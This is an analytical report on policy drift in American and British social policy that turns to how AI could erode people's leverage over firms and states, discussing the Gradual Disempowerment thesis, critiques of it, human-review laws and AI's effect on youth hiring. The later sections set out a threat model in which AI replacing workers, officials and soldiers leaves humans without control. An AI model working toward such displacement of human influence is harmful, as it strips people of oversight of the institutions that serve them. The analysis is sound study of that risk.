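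The workarounds can conflict with each other too. Many union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, which can deprive members of rights under state employment law. Such divisions hurt reformers more than their opponents, who can vote against the same bill even if they disagree about almost everything else.

Drift therefore delays and redirects mobilisation, at least in these cases. A smaller case that Galvin and Hacker take from Chloe Thurston's research suggests the delay can be short. Into the 1970s, American mortgage lenders treated women as poor credit risks, partly because they expected pregnancy to interrupt women's earnings. This view of women as poor risks became harder to defend as more women took paid jobs and evidence grew that they were lower risks. Women's organisations that already existed for other purposes took up the issue, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination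 in lending. But the lending rules had excluded women from the start, so the campaign was only partly a fight against drift.

### Disability insurance

Drift can also expand a programme, and the politics are then rather different. Congress created Social Security Disability Insurance in 1956 for workers who could no longer work. It intended a small programme with strict rules that excluded conditions doctors could not verify with objective tests. Galvin and Hacker report that recipients grew from 0.18% of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016, although they label the same series as a share of adults in their chart.

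Much of the growth had causes outside the programme. Women entered paid work in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s and so earned the right to claim. Jobs for less educated men disappeared in the 1990s, and the workforce aged in the 2000s. Officials also faced more complicated cases than the original rules were designed for, and some interpreted eligibility generously.

The 1984 law that followed the backlash against President Reagan's removal of recipients changed the procedure for ending benefits. It also told the Social Security Administration to write new standards for mental disorders, pain and combinations of impairments, and to give more weight to the applicant's own doctor. Examiners, who had relied almost entirely on medical measurements, then had to judge whether a person could realistically hold a job. By the mid-2000s more than half of recipients had mental or musculoskeletal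 conditions. These recipients tended to be younger and stayed on the programme longer.

Given this history, disability insurance is only partly a case of drift. The 1984 law was an open revision, and some of the officials' reinterpretation was conversion, as Galvin and Hacker partly concede. The effect of women's employment and an ageing workforce fits their definition of drift much better, but they do not estimate how much of the growth it explains.

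In the 1950s the programme's main supporters were liberal Democrats and trade unions. By the 1980s they also included organisations for particular disabilities, self-help groups, specialist lawyers and charities that guided applicants through the process. Business groups opposed the programme at first but largely gave up. Payroll taxes spread its cost across millions of workers, so no organised group lost enough to make reform a priority. Conservative politicians and some economists complained that the programme kept people out of work and would become unaffordable, but they never formed a united campaign.

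Some activists wanted disabled people to have access to jobs and public life as well as benefit payments. The National Council on the Handicapped, a federal agency whose members Reagan had appointed, urged Congress in 1986 to promote independence. On the left, the independent living movement objected to the pity it saw in disability programmes, but wanted to keep the payments. The two sides could agree on a new law more easily than on changes to disability insurance. In 1990, Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which banned discrimination and required employers to make reasonable adjustments, and left disability insurance in place.

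To receive benefits under one law, people have to show that they cannot work, but to win a claim against an employer under the other, they may have to show that they could work with an adjustment. Employers' lawyers used people's statements that they could not work to defeat their claims. The Supreme Court took up the conflict in 1999 but left trial judges to resolve it case by case.

The pressure for reform then eased without a major revision, as outside circumstances that had helped cause the drift reduced it for a time. The share of insured workers receiving benefits fell slightly between 2014 and 2018, as more recipients reached retirement age and moved to ordinary pensions. In 2019 the programme's trustees projected that its fund could pay full benefits until 2052, 20 years longer than they had projected the year before.

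### When erosion makes a deal possible

Erosion can end a stalemate by making the present policy unattractive even to those who block changes. Galvin and Hacker describe this with a spatial model, which places policies and preferences on a line.

Suppose a benefit has a real value of 10. Reformers want 12 and a blocker wants 7. Each prefers whichever value is closer to its own ideal, and any change needs the consent of both. Nothing between 7 and 12 can change, because an increase would move the benefit further from 7 and a cut would move it further from 12. Once the value falls below 7, the blocker also wants an increase, and will accept anything up to:

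highest acceptable value = (2 × blocker's preferred value) − current value

At a current value of 5, the limit is 9, because 5 and 9 are equally far from 7.

| Current real value | Highest value a blocker who wants 7 accepts | Highest value a blocker who wants 0 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (no increase) | 10 (no increase) |
| 7 | 7 (no increase) | 7 (no increase) |
| 6 | 8 | 6 (no increase) |
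| 5 | 9 | 5 (no increase) |
| 3 | 11 | 3 (no increase) |
| 2 | 12 | 2 (no increase) |

At 3% inflation, the real value of a fixed benefit takes about 12 years to fall from 10 to 7 and another 11 to reach 5. Legislators may therefore do nothing for years and then agree on an increase, even though no one's preferences have changed. The size of the increase depends on who writes the bill. At a value of 5, the blocker would propose 7 and reformers would accept it, but reformers would propose 9 or slightly less. Reformers can even gain from waiting, because further erosion raises the highest benefit the blocker would accept, but recipients get less in the meantime.

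The minimum wage shows how such a deal might look. In 2021 two Republican senators proposed raising the rate from $7.25 to $10. If $10 was their ideal, they should have accepted anything up to $12.75, but not the $15 that most Democrats wanted. This is only suggestive, because Democrats needed more than two Republican votes and the senators had tied their offer to immigration checks.

Inflation cannot end the stalemate when the blocker wants the benefit to be zero. It brings the real value closer to zero but never below it, so any increase still moves the policy away from what the blocker wants, however little the benefit buys. People who think the federal government should set no minimum wage, or that firms should not have to deal with unions, have roughly this preference.

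Groups that block reform can also change their minds. By the late 2000s, the decline of workplace health insurance was hurting American insurers and hospitals too, and some of the industries that had fought reform came to want a limited version of it. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver call this self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's effects make its revision more likely. The policy may impose losses that organised interests did not expect, give politicians a chance to appeal to voters' fear of loss, or widen the range of alternatives that lawmakers take seriously.

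Cash welfare changed through a similar process, but in the opposite direction. As more families received aid, even many Democrats came to see the programme as a political burden. By President Clinton's first term, 43 states had federal permission to experiment, and Wisconsin had designed a replacement built on work requirements and time limits. Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, united religious conservatives and opponents of public spending by arguing that welfare weakened families and so harmed children. This helped answer the old objection that penalising parents would hurt their children.

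But a policy undermines itself only if its effects hurt or alarm people who can do something about it. The drift of labour law deprived unions of members and money but left employers comfortable, so it strengthened the stalemate. Galvin and Hacker also acknowledge that major reforms usually need a change of lawmakers, and elections had brought in new lawmakers before the welfare law of 1996 and the health reform of 2010.

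### The five cases compared

The table compares the American and British cases. The speeds are average yearly losses, calculated from figures in the earlier sections. They measure different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Health insurance | Federal minimum wage | American cash aid | Labour law | British pensions and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.1% a year (share of workers with their employer's insurance, 1979–1998) | 2.6% a year (real value since 2009) | 2.3% a year (real AFDC benefit, 1970–1996) | 2.6% a year (private-sector membership rate since 1960) | 1.8% a year (pension relative to earnings, 1979–1995) |
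| Visibility | High for lost coverage, low for the legal exemption | High: one well-known number | Low, especially for SSI's savings limits | Low for the rules, high for some strikes | Low at first, high after the 75p increase |
| Who blocked updating | Employers, insurers and conservatives | Business groups and a Senate minority | State legislatures for AFDC; mostly inattention for SSI | Business groups and a Senate minority | Ministers with a Commons majority |
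| Other venues | States, within federal limits | States and ballot measures | States for cash payments, none for SSI limits | States for employment rights, hardly any for union rights | Hardly any |
| Strength of the losers | Weak uninsured people, later joined by powerful industries | Weak workers with union allies | Weak | Strong at first, then declining | Strong pensioners, weak working-age claimants |
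| Outcome | Partial revision in 2010 | Federal freeze, higher minimums in 30 states | AFDC replaced in 1996 without restoring benefits; SSI limits unchanged | Stalemate | Earnings link restored for pensions; working-age freeze ran its full term |

The speed of drift doesn't distinguish the cases that were reversed from those that remain deadlocked. Workplace insurance declined more slowly at first than the minimum wage did later. Its decline accelerated after 2000, but probably to only 2% to 3% a year, about the same rate as in the deadlocked cases. Visibility doesn't distinguish them either, because the minimum wage remains frozen even though it is among the best-known examples of drift in American politics.

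The strength of the groups that drift hurts fits the outcomes better. British pensioners recovered their link to earnings, and American health reform passed after powerful industries had begun to suffer from the old system. But strength is not enough, since unions still had many members when the Senate blocked their bill in 1978. They needed 60 votes and faced employers who gained from the stalemate, whereas a British government needed only a Commons majority and had good electoral reasons to please pensioners. Other venues clearly mattered for the minimum wage, because states could raise their own without Congress, but the federal rate stayed where it was.

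These patterns are a weak basis for prediction. Even if speed, visibility, blockers, venues and the losers' strength could each take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. Some rows also combine several programmes with different histories. The cases are famous examples of long-lasting drift, so they are little help in understanding policies that lawmakers quietly updated before anyone organised.

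Galvin and Hacker's own comparison has a similar weakness. They chose two cases that ended in reform and two that did not. In all four, they found old groups adapting or struggling, new groups forming and workarounds multiplying, so these reactions cannot by themselves explain why only two ended in reform. Similar groups might have formed without drift, since immigration, new kinds of jobs and the civil rights movement gave people other reasons to organise. Galvin and Hacker argue convincingly that old policies shape how people respond, but less convincingly about when those people win.

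### What indexation can and cannot fix

Indexation can prevent drift by changing what happens when nobody acts. If a benefit rises automatically with prices, opponents have to pass a law to erode it. By the late 1980s, programmes making up more than a third of the American federal budget had automatic inflation adjustments.

Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, studied six areas of policy, including Social Security, the minimum wage and income tax brackets, to find out why legislators agree to indexation. They give up the chance to vote for a popular increase before an election and take the credit, but Weaver concluded that they worry even more about blame. Indexation spares them from repeatedly having to choose between angering recipients and defending a higher budget.

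In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) attributed this caution to the fact that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The polling study by Lee and colleagues casts some doubt on that premise, since British voters rewarded expansions about as much as they punished cutbacks. Politicians may still act on the premise, or they may find the yearly argument tiresome.

Politicians also have reasons to refuse indexation. Opponents of a programme may want it to erode, and finance ministers may want inflation to make cuts they could not make openly. Even supporters may hesitate if they expect a better bargain later. In the spatial example, a blocker who wants 7 might offer to index the benefit at 7, but reformers who expect to get 9 after more erosion could reasonably decline. Recipients would probably be safer with the offer, since the later bargain might never come.

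Indexation also moves pressure onto other programmes. If a third of a budget is indexed and the government has to cut total real spending by 4% without touching that third, everything else has to fall by 6%. Programmes whose recipients are politically weak are the most likely to remain unindexed. Sweden, for example, indexes its pensions but not its child benefit. Some economists also argue that people whose incomes rise automatically with prices have less reason to support painful measures against inflation. A legislature that no longer votes on a benefit may also stop asking whether it still serves its purpose.

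*The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?*, a book chapter on automatic indexing, points out that an index keeps a policy the same only by a particular measure, and that lawmakers can use life expectancy or income inequality as well as prices and wages. Suppose people can claim a pension at 65 and live another 15 years on average. If that rises to 20 years, the same yearly pension pays the average person a third more in total. Linking the pension age to life expectancy would prevent this increase, but people who had expected to retire at 65 would experience the later pension age as a loss.

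A later legislature can weaken or suspend indexing, as Britain did with pensions in 1980 and tax thresholds in 2021. The decision is at least public, although its effects may take years to become large.

For many of the losses in these cases, there is no obvious index to tie the protection to. The National Labor Relations Act organises bargaining employer by employer, and a yearly percentage increase would not adapt that rule to subcontracting. As employers dropped health insurance, a formula might have increased a subsidy automatically, but Congress would still have had to decide who should provide the coverage.

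Congress could give an agency the power to revise rules as they become outdated. That works only while the agency's members are willing to act and the courts let them, and the National Labor Relations Board has recently lacked either willing members or the courts' approval. Congress could also set laws to expire unless it renews them, so that it has to reconsider them regularly. But opponents could then end a whole policy by doing nothing, as they ended the enhanced health insurance subsidies in 2025.

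## How AI could weaken human leverage under unchanged laws

Inflation caused much of the drift described so far, but new technology can also cause it. An American law on the privacy of stored messages came to protect much less as technology changed, and indexing to prices could not have prevented that. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to erode protections on a far larger scale, because firms and governments would need people less while people's legal rights stayed the same.

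### Email older than 180 days

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 set rules for when American investigators could read messages that communications companies stored for customers. Investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, to read an unopened message up to 180 days old, but a subpoena was enough for an older one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains. A subpoena only has to seek relevant material, and many agencies can issue one without asking a court, although the act required investigators who used one to notify the customer at some point.

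The limit made sense in 1986. Storage was so expensive that legislators assumed a user who left an email on a server for six months had abandoned it, according to Calabrese (2015). People usually downloaded their mail to their own computers, so little of it stayed with the provider. As storage became cheap, people began to keep years of mail on providers' servers. Suppose someone receives 20 emails a day and deletes none. After ten years the account holds 73,000 messages, and the warrant rule covers at most the latest 3,600, or about 5%.

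Congress expected the act to last a decade, perhaps two, before needing an update, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). A federal appeals court first corrected it in 2010, ruling the act unconstitutional to the extent that it let investigators obtain emails without a warrant. Investigators in that case had obtained about 27,000 of a suspect's emails this way. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but Google wrote in *A landmark vote for electronic privacy* that companies and the government had followed a warrant rule ever since.

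Updating the statute should then have been easy. Salgado (2015) told a House committee, in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, that the Justice Department had conceded there was "no principled basis" for treating older email differently. Fortune (2016) reported that the House voted 419 to 0 in April 2016 to require a warrant for email of any age.

The Senate never voted on the reform. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has no power to seek warrants, had objected that it would lose a way of getting email from people under investigation. Senator John Cornyn then proposed an amendment that would let the FBI obtain some records of electronic communications without a warrant. FCW's *Email privacy update stalls in Senate* (2016) reports that Cornyn refused to withdraw the amendment and that the bill's sponsors took the bill off the committee's agenda. The House passed the reform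 again in February 2017, according to The Register's *Feds snooping on your email without a warrant?* (2017), and members of both chambers reintroduced it in 2026.

The obstruction behind this drift is well documented, since not one House member voted against the update in 2016. But the court ruling had removed much of the practical harm, which left senators under less pressure to pass the update. The protection still rests largely on that ruling, which came 24 years after the act. The act also covers AI companies such as OpenAI, and Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that its exceptions to the warrant rule suit AI services even less than they suit email.

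### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about protections that, unlike the 1986 act, nobody wrote down. Its hypothesis is that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a sudden leap in technology, a rebellious AI system or anyone intending it.

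Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence governments and firms deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have human leverage, this report's term for the influence people have because firms and states need their work, taxes, service or votes. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

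AI could reduce this need in several areas:

- Work: Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may eventually do both. Firms can also copy AI cheaply, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it.
- Taxation: If AI produces most of a country's output, most tax revenue will come from AI profits, and a government will lose less by neglecting its citizens' skills.
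- Administration: Officials apply rules with some judgement, and they can object to bad ones. AI could apply the rules instead, and draft new ones that few people understand.
- Defence and policing: Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its population. Autonomous weapons and better surveillance would make their consent less necessary and protest easier to prevent.

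Formal rights could survive all this. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. Institutions would then respond less to people because ignoring them would have fewer consequences. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than before but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities.

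Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying. If the state supports the people who lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state while it stops depending on them.

State support would also expose people to ordinary policy drift. Policy would set the amount of a payment that replaced wages, and inflation could erode it. The typical maximum for American cash aid, for example, lost 45% of its value in 26 years. Even a payment indexed to prices would fall to half its original share of average income in about 14 years if that income grew by 5% a year after inflation.

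### How far this is policy drift

Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions may "drift" away from what people want, but they do not use the word in Hacker's sense. His definition covers only part of their argument, because much human leverage, such as employers' need for workers and governments' need for soldiers, never came from policy.

| Source of leverage | Formal rule behind it | What AI could change | Is it policy drift? |
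|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | A legal right to strike | A strike stops less output | Yes |
| Votes | A legal right to vote | Governments depend less on voters' cooperation between elections | Partly, since votes still decide who holds office |
| Taxes | Tax laws, but none that promises taxpayers influence in return | Revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages | No, although a tax on wages would drift as it raised less |
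| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Very little | Machines carry out the orders | No, because governments would have to choose the machines |
| Consumer spending | None | Households receive a smaller share of income | No |

A loss of leverage seems more accurately described as a changed circumstance that makes policies drift. The National Labor Relations Act, for example, protects strikes on the assumption that they hurt employers. If strikes no longer do, workers keep the right but gain little by using it. The same loss would weaken the people with the most reason to demand an updated law, much as falling membership weakened American unions.

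This also limits what a legislature can repair. Congress could restore the minimum wage by changing one number, but no such change would make firms need workers again. It could restrict AI, tax it, or require humans to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures as stopgaps, but warn that the more value is lost to a restriction, the harder firms will try to evade it. Countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI might also fall behind those that did not.

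### What a strike could still stop

How fast workers lose leverage depends on how their tasks fit together. Suppose a firm's work consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, and AI does 70 of them. If the firm's output is simply the sum of the tasks, a strike by all the remaining workers stops:

1 − 0.70 = 0.30, or 30% of output

Each further task that AI takes over reduces this by one percentage point, so workers lose leverage gradually.

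Now suppose that every task is indispensable, as air traffic control is to an airport. The people who do the remaining 30 tasks can still stop everything, and they could do so even if only one task were left to people. They lose this leverage only when AI takes over that last task.

Real firms probably lie between these extremes. The middle column of the table assumes that each missing task also makes the others less useful, so that the output left during a strike is the square of the automated share. With 70% of tasks automated, 49% of output continues and the strike stops the other 51%.

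| Tasks that AI does | Output a strike stops, if tasks simply add up | If tasks partly depend on each other | If every task is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column overstates workers' leverage. If the firm began with 1,000 workers, ten for each task, 990 of them have no leverage left when AI does 99% of the work. The other ten do a task the firm still needs, but the firm could replace them if some of the 990 can do it. American law lets an employer keep such replacements after a strike over pay. The firm also has an unusually strong reason to automate the last task, because a 30-day strike would cost it $30 million if it produces $1 million of output a day.

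Workers can also lose leverage before AI takes over their task. If a firm's AI could do the last human task during a strike, even poorly, the strike might cut output by 40% instead of stopping it entirely. The workers would then have lost more than half their leverage, even though they kept their jobs.

Wages may be a poor warning that people are losing leverage. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The rise would make sense if human work had become a bottleneck, and the early collapse is plausible because more and more people would be competing for the few tasks left.

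Rising wages would be consistent both with gradual disempowerment and with AI complementing human labour indefinitely. The difference is whether AI eventually takes over every task. Customers may insist on a human nurse or teacher, and some physical work may remain too expensive to automate. A law could also reserve a task for people, as a rule requiring a human pilot does. In that case, human leverage would depend on the law, and firms would have a reason to lobby against it.

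### Votes without work

The argument is less convincing about democracy, because a vote counts equally whether or not the voter has a job. Most British pensioners do no paid work, yet governments restored the link between pensions and earnings, introduced the triple lock and planned to spare the poorest pensioners a small tax bill. Votes can evidently protect people whom employers do not need, at least if they are numerous and turn out. American unions, by contrast, could still call large strikes in 1978 but failed to get their bill through the Senate.

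Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in a state that still depends on other people's work, including that of the officials who count the votes and the soldiers and police who accept the result. If machines replaced most of these workers, a government that ignored an election would have fewer people to fear. No existing democracy provides a test of this, because none has been able to function without most of its population.

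Rentier states are the closest comparison, but an imperfect one. Many were undemocratic before they had oil revenue, so the money may have helped rulers stay in power without eroding any democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is. That suggests established institutions can survive large oil revenues, although Norway also taxes its citizens heavily and still needs their work.

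Being needed is not enough to give people influence. Slave economies depended on the labour of people who had no rights. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states that relied on people still committed atrocities, but argue that this reliance set some limit, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The history they cite is better evidence that being needed gives people a last resort than that it explains most of what institutions do for them.

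Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A legislature could let AI draft most of its bills and still be in control if its staff could write them without AI. It would be in a much weaker position if it had dismissed those staff ten years earlier.

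### Labour's share of income

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of national income would probably be falling. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Economists who use other measures generally find some decline since about 2000. They attribute it to cheaper machinery, offshoring, the growth of dominant firms and weaker unions, but have not settled how much each contributed. The decline began long before today's AI systems existed, so they cannot have started it. AI may contribute to any further fall, but the total share alone would not show how much of that fall was due to AI.

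Labour's share of national income is also a doubtful measure of leverage. During the century in which it supposedly stayed near 60%, union membership in the American private sector rose from 14% to 36% of workers and then fell to 6%. Either unions had little effect on the share, or other changes offset their effect. In both cases, workers could lose much of their organised power while the share hardly moved, so a stable share is weak evidence that people still have the leverage they once had.

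Labour's share of income could also fall while workers' incomes rise. If an economy doubles in size while labour's share drops from 60% to 40%, workers together earn a third more than before but direct a smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as the milder form of disempowerment. People might make up the difference by owning stock in AI companies, and would then keep some influence as investors and consumers. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs.

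They propose more direct measures, such as the share of output that AI produces, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions they make. Strike records could also help. If strikes of similar size and length stopped less and less output in the most automated firms, that would be better evidence of lost leverage than the national income figures.

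### Who might block an update

Someone would still have to notice the loss and change the law. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to do so. AI systems that compete for attention would keep officials busy with visible crises, experts in long-term problems would leave, and outdated values would become fixed in the systems that allocate resources. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as ways to contest AI decisions. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of any government, so the paper is an untested extension of the hypothesis.

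The evidence is better on attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. By the technology industry's count, state legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Republicans in Congress wanted a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

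President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that neither the president nor the commission has that power. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a milder one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

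In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. It would stop states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave them free to regulate how people and businesses use AI.

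Pre-emption is an open change of law rather than drift, but it can cause drift later by preventing states from updating their rules, as it did in labour law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the bill on these grounds at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. His concern is legitimate, but a single standard would have to keep up with the technology.

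In November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Federal minimum wage law already works this way, and states have set their own minimums far above $7.25. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

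These disputes show that organised interests will try to limit AI regulation and can lose badly. The disputes are weaker evidence about human leverage, because most of the state laws involved concern safety, disclosure and consumer protection. The FRONTIER Act would not stop a state from taxing automation or supporting workers who lose their jobs to it. For now, no federal statute bars states from regulating AI in general, and state legislatures can keep passing laws while the Justice Department challenges them in court.

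## Whether losses caused by AI are visible enough to be resisted

State legislatures can still pass laws on AI, but they mostly respond to harms that somebody has noticed and complained about. A mass layoff has a date and a known employer, but when a firm quietly stops recruiting trainees, nobody can say who would have got the jobs. If AI mainly deprives people of opportunities they never hear about, resistance may form as slowly as it did against policy drift.

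### Jedlička's objection

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios underrate resistance. It criticizes gradual disempowerment and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Both scenarios describe only feedback that makes the harm worse, such as lobbying by companies that profit from replacing workers. Neither traces a path from layoffs to a protest movement and then to a law that stops the layoffs.

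Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out how people interpret events. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, he writes that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. Such beliefs have political effects once organisations take them up, as Marxist movements did with Marx's account of industrial society. Organising also provokes opposition, so people whose jobs depend on AI companies may come into conflict with people who have lost work to AI. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

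His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, but he thinks today's threatened workers may organise better because many are highly skilled professionals. He also allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. These concessions are sensible, but they make his account compatible with almost any outcome, and he does not say when resistance succeeds.

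Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. In their view, the resistance Jedlička expects depends on the human leverage that AI is eroding, because unions lose bargaining power when employers can use AI instead of workers.

They disagree mostly about the order of events. People who organise while firms and governments still need them can get protections written into law, but people who wait may find that a strike no longer costs anyone much. This argument does not cover every kind of resistance, since people can vote or break machines without having a job that an employer needs done. But the British government defeated the Luddites with soldiers and the death penalty, and automated forces would make such repression easier.

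The American drift cases give each side some support. Unions and low-paid workers organised, as Jedlička would expect, but Congress blocked most of what they wanted.

### Losses that people notice

Jedlička counts the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, among the early signs of resistance. The writers stopped work for 148 days, and AI was one of several issues. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material, which protects writers' credits and pay. Studios also may not require writers to use AI, and must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. The contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which protects jobs that studios might otherwise never have created.

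The writers already had a union, and they won these terms while studios still depended on their work. Most workers whose jobs AI may affect have neither advantage. The contract ran for only three years, so the union has to defend the terms in each new negotiation. A strike would be harder to win if studios could produce usable scripts without writers.

Layoffs are also easy to see, but it is often unclear whether AI caused them. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting, and that companies used it as an excuse. An employer may blame AI because that sounds more modern than admitting to weak sales, or avoid mentioning it for fear of a backlash. Company statements are therefore weak evidence of how many jobs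 AI has replaced.

Many young Americans already blame AI. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had affected hiring in their field. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 81% of Generation Z (born roughly from the late 1990s to the early 2010s) expected AI to reduce job opportunities. It also cited a Gallup survey of 1,500 young Americans in which the share enthusiastic about AI had fallen from 36% to 27% within a year.

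These polls do not fit the usual picture of drift, in which people overlook a loss or fail to connect it with a policy. Many people have settled on a cause before economists have agreed on one. That supports Jedlička's argument, because people can mobilise around a belief whether or not it is correct. But public support has not been enough to raise the federal minimum wage.

### What a human reviewer adds

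Some lawmakers have responded by requiring a person to take part in decisions. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire a worker. How much such a law protects workers depends on what the person does. A manager may reach a different conclusion from the software after reading the file and talking to the worker, but could also approve every recommendation unread and still claim to have made the decision.

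Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues add that reviewers may need further AI systems to understand the decisions they are checking.

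A review requirement can itself drift. Suppose a law requires an official to confirm every decision on a benefit claim, and the official has eight hours a day for this. With 10 claims a day, each gets 48 minutes. If software prepares the cases faster and the official receives 100 a day, each gets less than five minutes, and the same law protects claimants less.

Even a weak human review leaves a named person responsible, and a dismissed worker can question that person or a court can call them as a witness. This makes it easier to trace a loss to a decision. Legislators could strengthen the review requirement by limiting the number of cases per reviewer and publishing how often reviewers overrule the software.

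### Jobs that firms never offer

California's law covers dismissals, but American payroll records suggest that young workers are losing ground mainly because firms hire fewer of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It uses ratings from earlier research to sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

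They then compared employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

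The overall figures barely show this decline. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Employment among all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in them did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

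Few of those affected can point to a job they lost. KERA News interviewed Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews without an offer. She suspects that AI is part of the reason, but she cannot know which employers would have hired her otherwise. Rejected applicants also have no shared workplace to organise in and no employer to strike against.

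Freelancers are in a similar position, because a client can stop ordering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance machine learning work rose by 24%, so the gains and losses went to different people.

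### Whether AI caused the employment gap

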